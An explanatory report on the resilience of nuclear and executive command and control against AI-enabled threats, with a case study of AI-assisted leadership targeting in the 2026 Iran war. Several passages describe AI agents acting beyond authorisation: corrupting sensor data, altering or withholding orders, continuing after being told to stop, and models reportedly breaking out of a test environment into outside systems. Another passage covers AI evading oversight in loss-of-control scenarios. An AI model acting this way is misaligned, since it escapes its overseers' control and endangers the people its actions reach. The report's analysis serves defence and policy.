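# Resilience of executive command and control against AI-enabled threats

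## What executive command and control is and how AI could undermine it

Executive command and control is the set of people, procedures and equipment through which a country's top leaders learn what is happening, decide what to do, and direct the forces and agencies that carry it out. It extends from a president or prime minister, with a few ministers and senior officers, to missile crews, ship captains, police chiefs and network engineers. Command authority, the recognised legal right to give an order that others must obey, binds them together.

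Executive command and control is best documented for nuclear weapons, especially American ones, and most of the vocabulary comes from there. Nuclear command is an imperfect model because much of the detail is secret and few other government decisions leave only minutes to think. But it is the natural place to start because planners design it to work while someone is trying to destroy it.

AI threatens command both as a tool that a rival state can use against it and as an agent that can do damage nobody authorised. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that can plan to achieve goals, carry out multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight, for instance by creating files, using the web or delegating to other agents. An AI agent is rogue if it acts against the wishes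 of everyone entitled to direct it and they cannot readily stop it.

### One decision in five stages

*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), written for the Federation of American Scientists, works through a hypothetical attack in which sensors report missiles heading for the United States. Leaders might have as little as 15 to 30 minutes if the missiles come from another continent, and only minutes if a submarine fires them.

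The first stage is warning, in which satellites detect the heat of a launch and ground radars track the missile. According to *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), the American system raises an alert only when at least two independent kinds of sensor detect the threat. False warnings have still occurred. In 1979, a training tape caused one at NORAD, the North American air defence command, and officers convened a conference to assess the threat but did not escalate to the next one. A rival could now use AI to cause such errors deliberately, by breaking into sensor networks or poisoning the data used to train a detection algorithm. An uncontrolled AI agent in the same networks could also corrupt the data while carrying out an unrelated task.

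In the next stage, advice, officers and officials turn the reports into an account of events and a list of options, and present both to the leader over secure conference lines. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that adversaries will probably attack this stage. They might use fabricated audio or video of leaders, or disinformation that language models tailor to distort warning indicators and even internal military messages. The advisers' own AI tools are also a weak point. Errors by these tools, or omissions by a tool that has drifted from its instructions, can reach a leader who does not know that AI had any part in the briefing. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt, makes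 such faults harder to catch.

A leader or group of leaders must then decide. In the United States only the president may order nuclear use, while India gives the role to a political council under the prime minister. AI could help a rival find and kill a leader, or cut the leader off from advisers. It could also do harm without targeting the leader. Shanahan gives the example of AI that reliably tracks missile submarines, because a government that fears losing its deterrent has more reason to strike early. An AI agent that disabled communications in the capital would similarly leave leaders less time to think, whatever its goal.

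The decision becomes an order once the leader has proved their identity. An American president does this with codes from a card, the "biscuit", and chooses among options that planners have prepared. The Pentagon's command centre and Strategic Command, which is responsible for the nuclear forces, then turn the choice into a short encrypted message and send it by several routes at once, including very-low-frequency radio, which penetrates seawater. Authentication means checking that an order comes from someone entitled to give it and that nobody has altered it on the way. A rival could jam the message or try to forge one, and forgery looks much easier outside the nuclear system, where a minister may give an order by telephone. An AI agent with access to a message system could change, misroute or withhold orders.

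In the last stage, execution, crews check the message against sealed codes, and two people must independently confirm it and act. On most American weapons, an electronic lock called the permissive action link blocks arming until it receives the right code. Hays sees danger in bringing AI into this stage, because a rival could corrupt or deceive the software that controls arming, and because the locks exist partly to slow things down. Most government orders pass through fewer safeguards. An AI agent that runs part of a supply network or steers drones might continue after its commander has told it to stop. General Anthony Cotton, as head of Strategic Command, included both knowing when to shoot and knowing when to stop in a summary of what nuclear command equipment is for.

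Only the 1979 alarm in this account happened. Hays's attack scenario is hypothetical, and the AI failures are inferences from how command systems work.

### What AI agents can do in late 2026

Some of those inferences rest on abilities that AI agents already have. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete, based on how long the same task takes human testers. In METR's original results, time horizons doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR has since added tasks that would take people far longer, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) adds that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

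AI models are weaker at tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America describes two of METR's messier tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. On evaluation design, however, the newest models have moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues more strongly that models do worse on messy work. It finds that, at an 80% success rate, time horizons estimated from METR's series are 33 times longer than those OpenAI records on its internal work, and 41 times longer than Google's.

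The gap probably matters less for some attacks on command than for others. Breaking into a computer has a clear test of success, and it resembles the work on which models have improved fastest. Deceiving experienced officers throughout a week-long crisis looks more like the work that models still do poorly.

AI models have already broken into real computer systems. According to a commentary in Small Wars Journal (2026), Anthropic reviewed its recent cybersecurity tests after an autonomous AI cyberattack involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It found three instances in which its models had reached the internet from a test environment and entered the systems of three outside organisations without permission. A contractor may have left the environment connected to the internet by mistake. Because the models were taking hacking tests at the time, the incidents are better evidence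 that they can break into systems than that they have a settled aim to escape control. The incidents also do not show that an agent could enter a hardened military network.

### Nuclear command and NC3

Writers on nuclear weapons often run two terms together. Nuclear command (in full, nuclear command and control) is the exercise of authority over nuclear operations, which in the United States belongs to the president. Shanahan, following American doctrine, gives it five functions:

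- managing the forces, which covers assigning, training and maintaining them;
- planning;
- monitoring the situation;
- deciding;
- directing the forces, which includes halting an operation as well as starting one.

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the facilities, equipment, communications, procedures and people used to do all this. By some estimates, the American version includes more than 200 separate systems.

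Writers use the terms loosely, and Saltini and colleagues assign the same five functions to NC3 itself. The distinction is still useful because authority and the means of exercising it can fail separately. A president whom everyone recognises may be unable to reach a submarine, or two people may claim to be president while communications work perfectly.

Specialists disagree about whether AI is entering NC3. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3 or into formal decision procedures. Two months earlier, Saltini and colleagues had judged it highly likely that integration was already under way. Their evidence is suggestive at best. They cite Strategic Command's statements of intent and partnerships in which American nuclear laboratories test models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but laboratory testing does not show that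 a model has been connected to a command post.

AI can influence a nuclear decision from outside NC3, so the dispute matters less than it seems. Shanahan regards its use in neighbouring systems, such as intelligence sensors and conventional weapons, as almost certain. Many American systems also serve both nuclear and conventional missions. This sharing, which specialists call entanglement, means that an attack on one kind of force can also affect the other. A fault in an ordinary surveillance tool could therefore influence a nuclear decision even if no one had approved AI for that purpose.

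### Always and never

The oldest requirement of nuclear command is that the weapons always work when a lawful authority orders their use and never work otherwise. Feaver (2017), in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, explained to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee why these two demands conflict. If a first strike could leave the arsenal unusable, an enemy would have a strong incentive to strike early in a crisis. Yet a single accidental or unauthorised detonation might set off a war that threatens civilisation. The official terms, according to Hays, are positive control for "always" and negative control for "never".

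Command and control must ensure that weapons can be used when properly ordered and are not used otherwise, and most safeguards that strengthen one of these aims somewhat weaken the other. Pre-delegation, which gives subordinates authority in advance to act in stated conditions without a new order, can allow forces to respond even after an attack on the leadership, but it also raises the risk that a confused or disobedient officer uses a weapon. Locks and codes reduce that risk, but a system that requires too many of them may, in Feaver's phrase, "fail impotent", meaning that weapons cannot be used even when properly ordered.

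AI makes it harder to guard against forged orders while ensuring that real ones can still be given and carried out. A government that fears forged orders will want more checks on every message, but an attacker can jam each check and a frightened crew can get it wrong. If it also fears losing its leaders in the first hour, it will want to spread authority more widely, which gives a forger more people to deceive.

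Equipment alone cannot settle the balance. Feaver ranks people as most important, followed by rules and procedures, then hardware. Past reviews of nuclear command found more problems with rules and people than with machines. In the "paradox of control", the more tightly leaders restrict their subordinates, the more reason subordinates have to invent work-arounds that the leaders may not know about. Feaver would instead spend money on giving leaders more time to decide, through better communications with advisers or missile defences that let a president wait before responding.

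War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* states the "never" half as a ban on launching without a legal order. Authentication codes can establish who sent an order, but not whether the sender had the right to give that particular order, which is why American forces also train their members to refuse illegal ones.

### Resilience and five questions

Official documents tend to describe resilience as survival. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review requires NC3 to provide command "at all times and under all circumstances", including during and after an attack (quoted in National Institute for Public Policy, 2024). Survival is necessary but not enough, because a president who is alive in a working bunker but believes a false report cannot command well. Davis (2019), in *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, wanted American modernisation to put more emphasis on assuring control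 and on avoiding accidents and ill-informed or unwise nuclear use. Kunce and Kania (2026), in *Organizing Power*, define resilience for governments in general as the capacity to absorb shocks, adapt quickly and keep acting together without breaking political legitimacy or social cohesion. Hays adds an engineering requirement that a failure in one part should degrade the whole gradually, not bring it down.

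For executive command, then, resilience is the ability to go on making lawful and well-informed decisions under attack, to get them carried out, and to recover control where it has slipped. Five questions test for it:

1. **Can a lawful leader still decide?** Someone with a recognised right to command must be alive, reachable and free to think. If the leader is dead, a successor must be able to take over without dispute, which is the business of continuity plans.
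2. **Is what the leader is told true?** Warnings and advice can both be wrong, and the leader needs some independent way to check them.
3. **Do orders arrive, and can the people who receive them verify them?**
4. **Do people obey lawful orders and refuse unlawful ones?** The same holds for any machine that acts on orders, although a machine has no training in the law of war to fall back on unless somebody has built in an equivalent.
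5. **Can a government notice that it has lost control, and regain it?**

Nuclear planners have given less attention to noticing a loss of control and regaining it than to the rest of command and control, and AI makes both more important. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is either extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree widely about how likely that is. It would require AI systems that can undermine human control, including by evading oversight and carrying out long-term plans, and that are also inclined to do so. A government can lose control in a more limited way well before such systems exist. If an intruder, human or machine, can alter both outgoing orders and incoming reports, leaders may issue instructions for hours before they learn that nobody is following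 them.

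## How nuclear states keep command working after an attack

By the late 1950s, Soviet missiles could reach Washington in about half an hour, so American planners had to assume that a war might begin with the deaths of the people who would order retaliation. Alongside safeguards against unauthorised use, they needed what Hays calls "fail-deadly" mechanisms, which guarantee retaliation even after a strike on the leadership. The United States pursued both aims with many layers of people, aircraft, bunkers and radio links. Britain and the Soviet Union took different approaches.

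### From sensor to president

The hypothetical attack in Hays's report arises from a crisis in the Baltic. It follows months of cyber attacks, some mapping weak points in NC3 and others trying to poison the data used to train AI. Russia then disperses its mobile missiles, American satellites detect heat that might mean launch preparations, and a radar in Alaska picks up unusual reflections over the Arctic. Before anyone has fired, American forces move up the DEFCON scale, whose five levels run from peacetime readiness to imminent nuclear war. Each step tightens procedures and adds to the strain on crews.

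If missiles are launched, the first report will probably come from the Space-Based Infrared System, a group of satellites that detect rocket exhaust. Radars in Alaska, Greenland and England cover the polar routes, and others in Massachusetts and California detect missiles launched from submarines. Coverage to the south is thinner because the military closed radars in Texas and Georgia, which makes it harder to satisfy the rule that two kinds of sensor must confirm an attack. In 2021 China tested a weapon that could approach from that direction.

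NORAD judges whether the attack is real, while a separate command directs any response. Cold War planners divided the work this way to keep an alarm from leading directly to a launch. Officers then hold up to three kinds of conference: one to assess the warning, one to coordinate a response and one to oversee the sending of orders. The president, the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and Strategic Command join over secure lines and follow a script.

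Hays gives only a total of 15 to 30 minutes of warning for these steps. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who spent decades studying command systems, published unofficial estimates for some of them. He estimated that NORAD's assessment would take about three minutes and that missiles would leave their silos about five minutes after a president's order. These estimates leave about 7 to 22 minutes for the other steps.

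| Step | With 30 minutes' warning | With 15 minutes' warning |
|---|---|---|
| NORAD assesses the warning | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Staff reach the president, advisers confer, the president decides | 22 minutes | 7 minutes |
| The order goes out and silo missiles launch | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |

Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs of having six minutes to decide, which is close to the shorter case. A missile launched from a submarine near the coast would leave almost no time for a decision.

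A US president faces a deadline only when trying to launch the silo missiles before incoming warheads destroy them. The United States deliberately does not say whether it would fire on warning, after the first explosions, or after the whole attack had landed. Firing on warning requires the command system to work for half an hour, while waiting could require it to work for days with much of it destroyed.

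### From president to crew

A military aide who stays near the president carries the "football", a briefcase with war plans, authentication codes and communications equipment. The president can choose a prepared option or one that Strategic Command has adapted to the crisis, and can give the order from the White House, Air Force One or an airborne command post.

The message then travels over ultra-high-frequency radio and satellite links built to resist jamming, and from Navy aircraft that trail very long wire antennas to reach submerged submarines. Having several routes helps only if a single attack cannot disable them all. In addition to the sealed codes and the two-person rule, knowledge is divided so that no one person knows enough to complete the critical arming steps alone.

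Bombers, silo missiles and submarines differ in how much chance they give commanders to reconsider. Commanders can recall bombers in flight. They can launch silo missiles fastest but cannot disable them after launch. Submarines are the most likely to survive an attack, so they are best suited to a delayed reply, but they are also the hardest to contact during an attack and depend most on the radio links.

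### Keeping someone in charge

American law is fairly clear about who succeeds a president. Under the Twenty-fifth Amendment, the vice president takes over if the president dies or cannot serve. The Presidential Succession Act of 1947 extends the line to the Speaker of the House, the president pro tempore of the Senate and then the cabinet, starting with the secretary of state.

Succession is harder in practice because many of the president's potential successors work within a few miles of one another, and someone has to establish that those higher on the list are dead or incapacitated before the next can act. In March 1981, with Reagan in hospital after a shooting and the vice president on a flight back to Washington, Secretary of State Alexander Haig told reporters that he was in control at the White House, although he was not next in line. This confusion arose even though the telephones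 were working.

Planners have tried to cover the gap with fixed command sites and aircraft. The Pentagon houses the main command centre. Raven Rock, inside a Pennsylvania mountain, is an alternate if Washington is struck, and Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado supports the defence of North America. An enemy knows where all three are. Hays adds that many important sites cluster around Washington and Colorado Springs, where one attack or disaster could affect several at once. Mobile ground posts would help, but almost nothing about them is public.

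The White House's own shelter is changing. Hays describes the Presidential Emergency Operations Center, a Second World War bunker, as a working part of the system. Axios' *Ballroom above, bunker below* (2026) cites a January CNN report that the bunker was dismantled during the demolition of the East Wing and that a modern replacement was planned. According to OPB's *Trump's ballroom fight sheds new light on an underground White House bunker* (2026), President Trump has since said that the military is building "a big complex" under the new ballroom. The president may still have a shelter in the meantime, because three former officials say in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Secret White House bunker undercuts Trump’s ballroom lawsuit, ex-officials say* (2026) that the government built a much deeper bunker there more than a decade ago.

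A bunker protects leaders only if they reach it in time. In the late 1970s, President Carter had his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, run unannounced evacuations of the White House, which exposed serious shortcomings.

Aircraft are harder to target than bunkers. The E-4B, a converted Boeing 747, can carry the president and the defence secretary and is shielded against the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion. The Navy's E-6B relays orders to submarines, serves as an airborne command post and can launch silo missiles if their control centres are destroyed. During the Cold War the Air Force kept a command aircraft in the air continuously.

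If the ground centres fail, a general or admiral aboard the airborne command post can direct nuclear operations with a staff of about 20. Classified procedures set out when that authority passes to the officer. The arrangement looks close to pre-delegation, although outsiders cannot tell how much freedom the officer has.

Putting three backup jobs on one type of aircraft risks common-mode failure, where one fault or attack disables several supposedly independent backups. Both types of aircraft also need airfields, tankers and safe airspace. A fleet-wide software fault or the loss of a few bases could remove several layers that look separate on a diagram of the system.

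### The continuity rules in force

The published continuity rules may not be the ones in force. In August 2024 the Federal Emergency Management Agency issued its *Federal Continuity Directive*, which sets requirements for departments' continuity programmes under an older presidential policy, PPD-40. A new National Continuity Policy followed on 19 January 2025, President Biden's last full day in office, but its text does not appear to be public. The main public evidence of it is the White House's *Executive Order on the Partial Revocation of Executive Order 13961* (2025), issued the same day, which replaces references to an earlier executive committee with references to a "Restricted Principals Committee" described in the new policy.

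In March 2025, President Trump ordered the national security adviser to review every national continuity policy and recommend changes within 180 days. That deadline passed in September 2025, apparently without a published result. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published plan would help an attacker. But outsiders cannot tell whether current plans call for activation when data or orders are corrupted, or only after physical destruction.

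Two directives from June 2026 affect the equipment more than the succession. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) speeds up the adoption of AI across the military and intelligence agencies. It requires their AI to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor and correct its operation. The public text does not mention nuclear command, but the memorandum orders a classified annex. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) replaces directives from 1990 and 2022 on the cybersecurity of national security systems. Federal law puts systems for commanding military forces in that category, so the new policy should apply to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) even where it does not name them.

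### Britain's letters and the Soviet Perimeter system

Britain has a much smaller nuclear force, all of it on submarines. A new prime minister writes four identical letters by hand, one for each missile submarine, telling the captain what to do if an attack has destroyed the government and all contact is lost. The crew locks the letter in a safe, and officials destroy it unopened when the prime minister leaves office. No letter has become public, but the options reportedly include retaliating, holding fire, using the captain's own judgement and joining an allied navy. Hays finds no public evidence that American submarines carry anything similar.

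A prime minister's letter to a submarine crew needs no satellite, aircraft or surviving successor, and nobody can alter it remotely. The prime minister can write it calmly before any attack, but cannot know who will attack, whether the survivors will want revenge or whether a ceasefire will be hours away. The letter also works only if the crew can fire without a code from London. British submarines are understood to operate this way, so Britain relies on trusting its officers, whereas the United States relies more on locks to prevent an unauthorised launch.

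The captain must also decide when to open the safe. The checks reportedly include listening for BBC Radio 4. AI might distort the evidence for opening the letter, though it does not threaten the letter itself. An attacker could make a surviving government appear destroyed by jamming the naval transmitters, or make a destroyed government appear to have survived by keeping convincing broadcasts on the air. Both scenarios are speculative, and a submarine has other sources of information, but the letter has no protection against a captain's mistake about whether to open it.

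The Soviet Union also worried that an attack could cut off its leadership, and it built a system called Perimeter, which entered service in 1985. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes it with the help of Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on it. In a crisis, the leadership could switch the system on. Sensors then monitored Soviet soil for signs of nuclear explosions, such as light, radiation and ground shocks, while the system checked whether its links to the leadership still worked. If there had been explosions and the links had failed, authority passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could launch command rockets, which would fly over the country and broadcast firing orders to the surviving nuclear forces.

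Soviet designers considered a version of Perimeter with no people in it but kept the officers, so the popular belief that it would end the world by itself is wrong, at least on this account. A Russian missile commander said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service, but its present condition and any use of AI in it are unknown outside Russia.

The case for Perimeter is stronger than its reputation suggests. A leader who trusts that retaliation will follow a real attack has less need to fire at the first alarm, and can wait to see whether it is false. But a few officers who cannot reach anyone would have to trust the sensor data and make a decision that would normally belong to a head of state. Moscow also kept the system secret, which removed most of its value as a deterrent.

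Perimeter's requirement for physical explosions gives some protection against a purely digital attack, because cutting the leadership's communications would meet only one of its two conditions. However, forged sensor readings could meet both, and the officers in the bunker would have little other information to check. Iran's devolved command in 2026 is a non-nuclear example of the same trade-off, since orders remain in force after the leaders are gone but restraint depends on whoever is left.

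### From isolated equipment to networks

Much American nuclear command equipment predates the internet, which gives it some protection because an intruder has few ways into an analogue circuit that connects to nothing else. But old parts wear out, and the original designers did not plan for satellite attacks or weapons that manoeuvre in flight. As the military connects old systems to digital ones, attackers gain new ways to introduce malware and forged signals, especially where the two meet.

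The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that modernising command, communications and early-warning systems would cost $79 billion over ten years. Hays cites contracts of about $13 billion for aircraft to replace the E-4B and $2.8 billion for the first two satellites of a new strategic communications network, which should replace the present one by the 2030s. The military is also adding missile-warning satellites in several orbits, because the current system depends on a few large ones that a former head of Strategic Command called "big, fat, juicy targets". The sensors that detect nuclear explosions, carried mainly on GPS satellites, have received less attention, and Hays thinks they could become a weak link.

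More satellites mean that an enemy has to destroy more of them, but they can also make warning reports harder to trust. The military's present nuclear warning satellites undergo strict certification to show that they will do exactly what their designers intended. Many of the newer ones lack this certification, and some designs mix military and commercial equipment. Hays asks how officers should weigh a report from an uncertified sensor when a certified one disagrees, and finds no settled answer. Responsibility is also divided between Strategic Command, which has led the whole enterprise since 2018, and several other organisations that still control parts of it.

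American nuclear command and control already uses simple AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which came out of a February 2025 workshop of 30 specialists, says that rule-based programs combine early-warning data from several command centres. The government is probably exploring machine learning as well, but the participants could not tell whether it was considering generative AI. They thought much of the system was too old to run modern AI, which leaves some time to decide where it belongs. They also knew of no American guidance for judging proposals to add AI. NSPM-11 has since ordered a policy on AI in national security systems generally.

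The most likely early uses of AI are maintenance, logistics and equipment monitoring, which both Hays and the workshop rate as low risk. Hays also lists telling real launches apart from sunlight and space debris, defending networks, and working out which forces have survived a strike. In early warning, the risk depends heavily on the kind of AI. The workshop was comfortable with rule-based programs that merge data, while Hays places automated threat assessment by opaque models among the most dangerous uses.

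### What the design assumes

Much of the protection for nuclear command, such as moving the president or launching the command aircraft, begins only after someone notices a sign of attack. Missiles are detectable because they produce heat, radar echoes and eventually explosions. An intruder who delays messages or changes readings may cause only what look like ordinary faults in old equipment. AI agents could make such intrusions cheaper to run for months across many systems, as in the opening of Hays's scenario. There is no public evidence that anyone has used them this way against NC3.

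AI could also help the defender here. A program that models the normal behaviour of thousands of links could flag a pattern too faint for a person to see. If it only raised flags for a person to investigate, its failure would do limited harm. The difficulty would be false alarms, because crews who see too many learn to ignore the tool.

A reachable successor is less certain than the long legal list of successors suggests. Shanahan warns that AI may make it possible to track mobile missile launchers continuously, and similar methods could help an enemy track command aircraft or officials. The enemy would still need weapons to kill them, so bunkers, dispersal and aircraft keep some of their value.

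AI meant to help poses a subtler danger. Hays suggests that software could detect jamming and reroute messages faster than people can, but warns that it might leave key decision-makers out of the new path, so that authority shifts to whoever remains connected. This could happen without any enemy intending it, and the people left out might not know. Fixed rules about who must stay on the line would reduce the danger but make rerouting somewhat slower.

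AI does the most damage to the assumption that the data can be trusted. The two-sensor rule is a good defence against a faulty radar or satellite, because heat and radar readings rarely go wrong in the same way. It protects much less well against data being corrupted after it leaves the sensors. If one program merges both streams before anyone sees them, a fault or an intruder in that program can produce two false confirmations of an attack, or erase both signs of a real one. Shanahan worries about errors passing from one AI model to the next in this way.

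During the 1979 false alarm, officers contacted the sensor sites directly, found that the sensors showed no attack, and disregarded the warning on their display. A modern system could keep that option by giving people access to the raw sensor readings without going through the AI, and by making them practise using it. The workshop's participants feared that such skills fade as people rely more on machines.

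More time would help with all three problems, and some participants hoped that better analysis would give leaders more of it. Others expected faster analysis to put pressure on leaders to decide faster. The report recommends comparing AI with changes in doctrine that might also give leaders more time. One such change is to stop planning to launch the silo missiles on warning. A president would then have far longer than seven minutes, but might lose many of those missiles. The president would also depend even more on the aircraft, radio links and successors that have to survive the attack.

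## Iran in 2026: an AI-assisted campaign against a country's leaders

Nuclear command planners have spent decades preparing for an attack that kills a country's leaders before they can respond. On 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States opened a war against Iran with such an attack, using conventional weapons. Israeli missiles hit the leadership compound in Tehran and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, along with the defence minister, the armed forces' chief of staff and the commander of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The Guards, a force separate from the regular army with its own missiles, navy and intelligence service, answered directly to Khamenei. Iran fired back within hours and was still firing when a ceasefire came more than five weeks later.

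These events happened, but the evidence about them varies in quality. Most of what outsiders know about how Israel found its targets comes from unnamed Israeli officials. Accounts of who was giving orders in Tehran come from anonymous insiders, foreign governments and analysts abroad.

### The morning meeting

American and Israeli planners divided up the targets before the war, and Israel took on killing Iran's leaders, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran's leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform*. Israeli intelligence had watched Khamenei and his closest advisers, whom it called the Group of Five, for much of the previous year. The group met almost every week, sometimes in well-protected places and sometimes not. Israel had considered striking the group before the 12-day war of June 2025, but agreed with Washington to put Iran's nuclear programme first.

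The group was due to meet on the evening of 28 February. When Israel learned that the meeting would be that morning instead, the attack's planners moved it forward. Khamenei was with relatives above ground in his residence when the missiles struck. His son Mojtaba had gone into a garden and survived with serious injuries.

Israel also tried to stop any warning from reaching the compound. It disrupted single components in several nearby phone towers so that the bodyguards' phones seemed busy to callers, according to The Jewish Chronicle, drawing on Financial Times reporting. This would have looked to a guard like an ordinary network fault.

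By late March the Israeli military said that more than 250 other senior officials had been killed, based on its own count and its own judgement of who was senior. The dead included the Guards' naval commander and Ali Larijani, who had been Khamenei's top adviser. Killing these people depended on access to Iran's airspace as well as on finding them. Israeli jets and drones could patrol constantly because the opening attacks had crippled Iran's air defences. A country that still controlled its airspace would probably have lost far fewer leaders, however well an enemy could track them.

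### How Israel found its targets

Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, had recruited spies inside the regime. *Israel hacked Tehran traffic cameras to track Khamenei ahead of assassination* (Berman, 2026) reports that the CIA also had human intelligence on Khamenei. Much of the remaining intelligence came from cameras, phones, payment systems and databases that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's cyber intelligence branch, had penetrated over several years.

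Israel gained much of this access after an exchange of cyber attacks with Iran about five years earlier. Its visible attacks disrupted traffic in Tehran, closed petrol stations and stopped members of the Basij, a militia under the Guards, from withdrawing cash. Israeli officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer that these disruptions hid a much broader effort to get inside Iranian networks.

Israel tracked Iran's leaders through the people around them. It had hacked nearly every traffic camera in Tehran and used the images to build files on the routines of bodyguards and drivers. One camera showed where they liked to park at Khamenei's compound, according to a Financial Times report cited by Lawfare. A leader can avoid phones and public streets, but drivers and guards still commute and call home. Iran cracked down on the guards' phone use in 2025, but one official said this set Israel back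 only temporarily, because people check their phones as soon as a shift ends.

Some of Iran's own security measures made its leaders easier to find. Its security forces kept databases of the sites where leaders would take refuge in an attack or uprising. Israel got into these databases, which made the sites much less useful as refuges. Iran had also routed the country's communications through a few central hubs so that it could cut citizens off from the internet. Officials, advisers and their relatives used the same hubs, so an intruder there could collect all their messages.

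Israel then searched the results with a classified AI platform, which officials describe only as a tool for extracting clues to leaders' lives and movements. According to Berman, algorithms built "pattern-of-life" models of top bodyguards, recording where each one normally went and when. According to The Defense Post, Israel also used social network analysis, which infers from people's contacts how they are connected and who takes part in decisions. On the day of the meeting, live camera feeds and phone data confirmed that it was going ahead. It is unclear from these reports how much of the analysis relied on recent AI, and pattern-of-life modeling and social network analysis are both considerably older than language models.

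### How much AI contributed

Israeli security officials call the platform one of the most consequential advances in espionage of the past decade. Raz Zimmt, a former Israeli intelligence officer who directs Iran research at a Tel Aviv institute, gives the most plausible reason, which is that Israel could always obtain much of this data but previously could not process it. Years of footage from a whole city, for example, are of little use if people have to watch it all themselves.

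The same officials also credit their informants and surprising carelessness by their targets. Israel had killed many of Iran's military leaders in its opening strike in June 2025. Eight months later, with American forces massed nearby, Khamenei and his lieutenants gathered above ground in central Tehran, although they had tunnels and bunkers beneath the compound. "Nobody can explain it," one Israeli official said. Diplomacy may be part of the explanation, because leaders who expected more talks would have had less reason to go underground. Israeli officials say that talks with Washington had broken off, but NDTV reports that they were due to resume the following week and that the mediator, Oman, had called the latest round fruitful.

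Israel could perhaps have carried out the first strike without the AI platform. It had known about the weekly meetings for months, it had spies, and it had cameras on the car park. AI probably mattered more in the following weeks, when the survivors had scattered and Israel had to find them one at a time, but nobody has published evidence separating the software's contribution from the informants'. Israel also has reasons to overstate the role of its software, which frightens the remaining leaders and draws attention away from its spies.

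A former Israeli officer said that in June 2025 Israel adjusted the strike that killed Amir Ali Hajizadeh, the Guards' aerospace commander, to follow him from an office to a nearby apartment. That implies very fast tracking, though not necessarily by AI. But in early March 2026 Israel destroyed a building in Qom where it expected dozens of members of the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader. They were meeting online instead, and all survived. An Israeli official later said the aim was to stop the meeting, not to kill anyone.

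More precise claims remain unproven, such as those about how many minutes AI cut from the "kill chain" between finding a target and striking it, or which model located which leader.

### Maven and the American campaign

The United States used a different system, mostly against different targets. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how an officer can select a target on the screen and receive options for attacking it, including which unit and weapon to use. After a strike, the system can review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

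The White House said that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. More than 2,000 were command-and-control targets. Maven can sort targets by type, including "senior commander", but there is no public evidence that it helped find Khamenei. Its role is clearer in the attack on the network that connected Iran's leaders to their forces.

Maven is a platform with many tools, some of which use AI for particular tasks, such as identifying objects or estimating collateral damage. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, warns against picturing it as a machine that takes in data and issues finished targets. RUSI thinks AI made the unprecedented pace of the strikes possible, but finds it unclear how closely people supervised the AI. Klare adds that the Pentagon merged Anthropic's model Claude with Maven in late 2024.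 This shows that Claude was available, but not what it contributed to any particular strike.

The campaign's worst known error came on its first day, when an American cruise missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. According to a preliminary military assessment, intelligence maps still showed the school as part of a military base, and it had entered an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told The New York Times that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. Both may have contributed, since people had failed to update the maps and a system that produces hundreds of targets a day leaves reviewers less time to catch such mistakes.

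### Why Iran kept firing

Iran had done much worse under similar pressure in June 2025. Israel killed key commanders in the first 48 hours, and Iran's missile salvos became smaller and less coordinated as the war went on. *Mosaic Defense and Dispersed Command* (Carvalho and Rego, 2026) attributes this partly to destroyed launchers and partly to vacant posts and confusion in the chain of command. By February 2026 Iran had learned from that failure, and the American build-up had given it weeks of notice.

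Iran's preparations rested on an older doctrine called mosaic defence. General Mohammad Ali Jafari developed it after watching American forces defeat Iraq's highly centralised army in 2003, and he put it into practice after becoming the Guards' commander in 2007. The Guards reorganised into 31 commands. According to The Soufan Center's *Iran's 'Mosaic Defense' Strategy* (2026), each unit has its own intelligence, weapons stockpile and command system, and can call on the local Basij. Farzin Nadimi, a defence specialist quoted in RFE/RL's *With Top Brass Dead, Iran Deploys Decentralized 'Mosaic' Strategy To Boost Defenses*, says that a provincial force cut off from Tehran should still be able to fight as a cohesive unit.

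The Guards also prepared for the loss of individual commanders. Reza Talaeinik, a deputy defence minister, said on television that each figure in the command structure had named successors spanning three ranks. American succession law, by contrast, runs through a list of political offices. Reuters (2026), citing six Iranian and regional sources, reported that the Guards had also delegated authority far down the ranks before the attack. Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said units were following general instructions given in advance. Iran had thus pre-delegated the decision to fire and at least some of the choice of targets.

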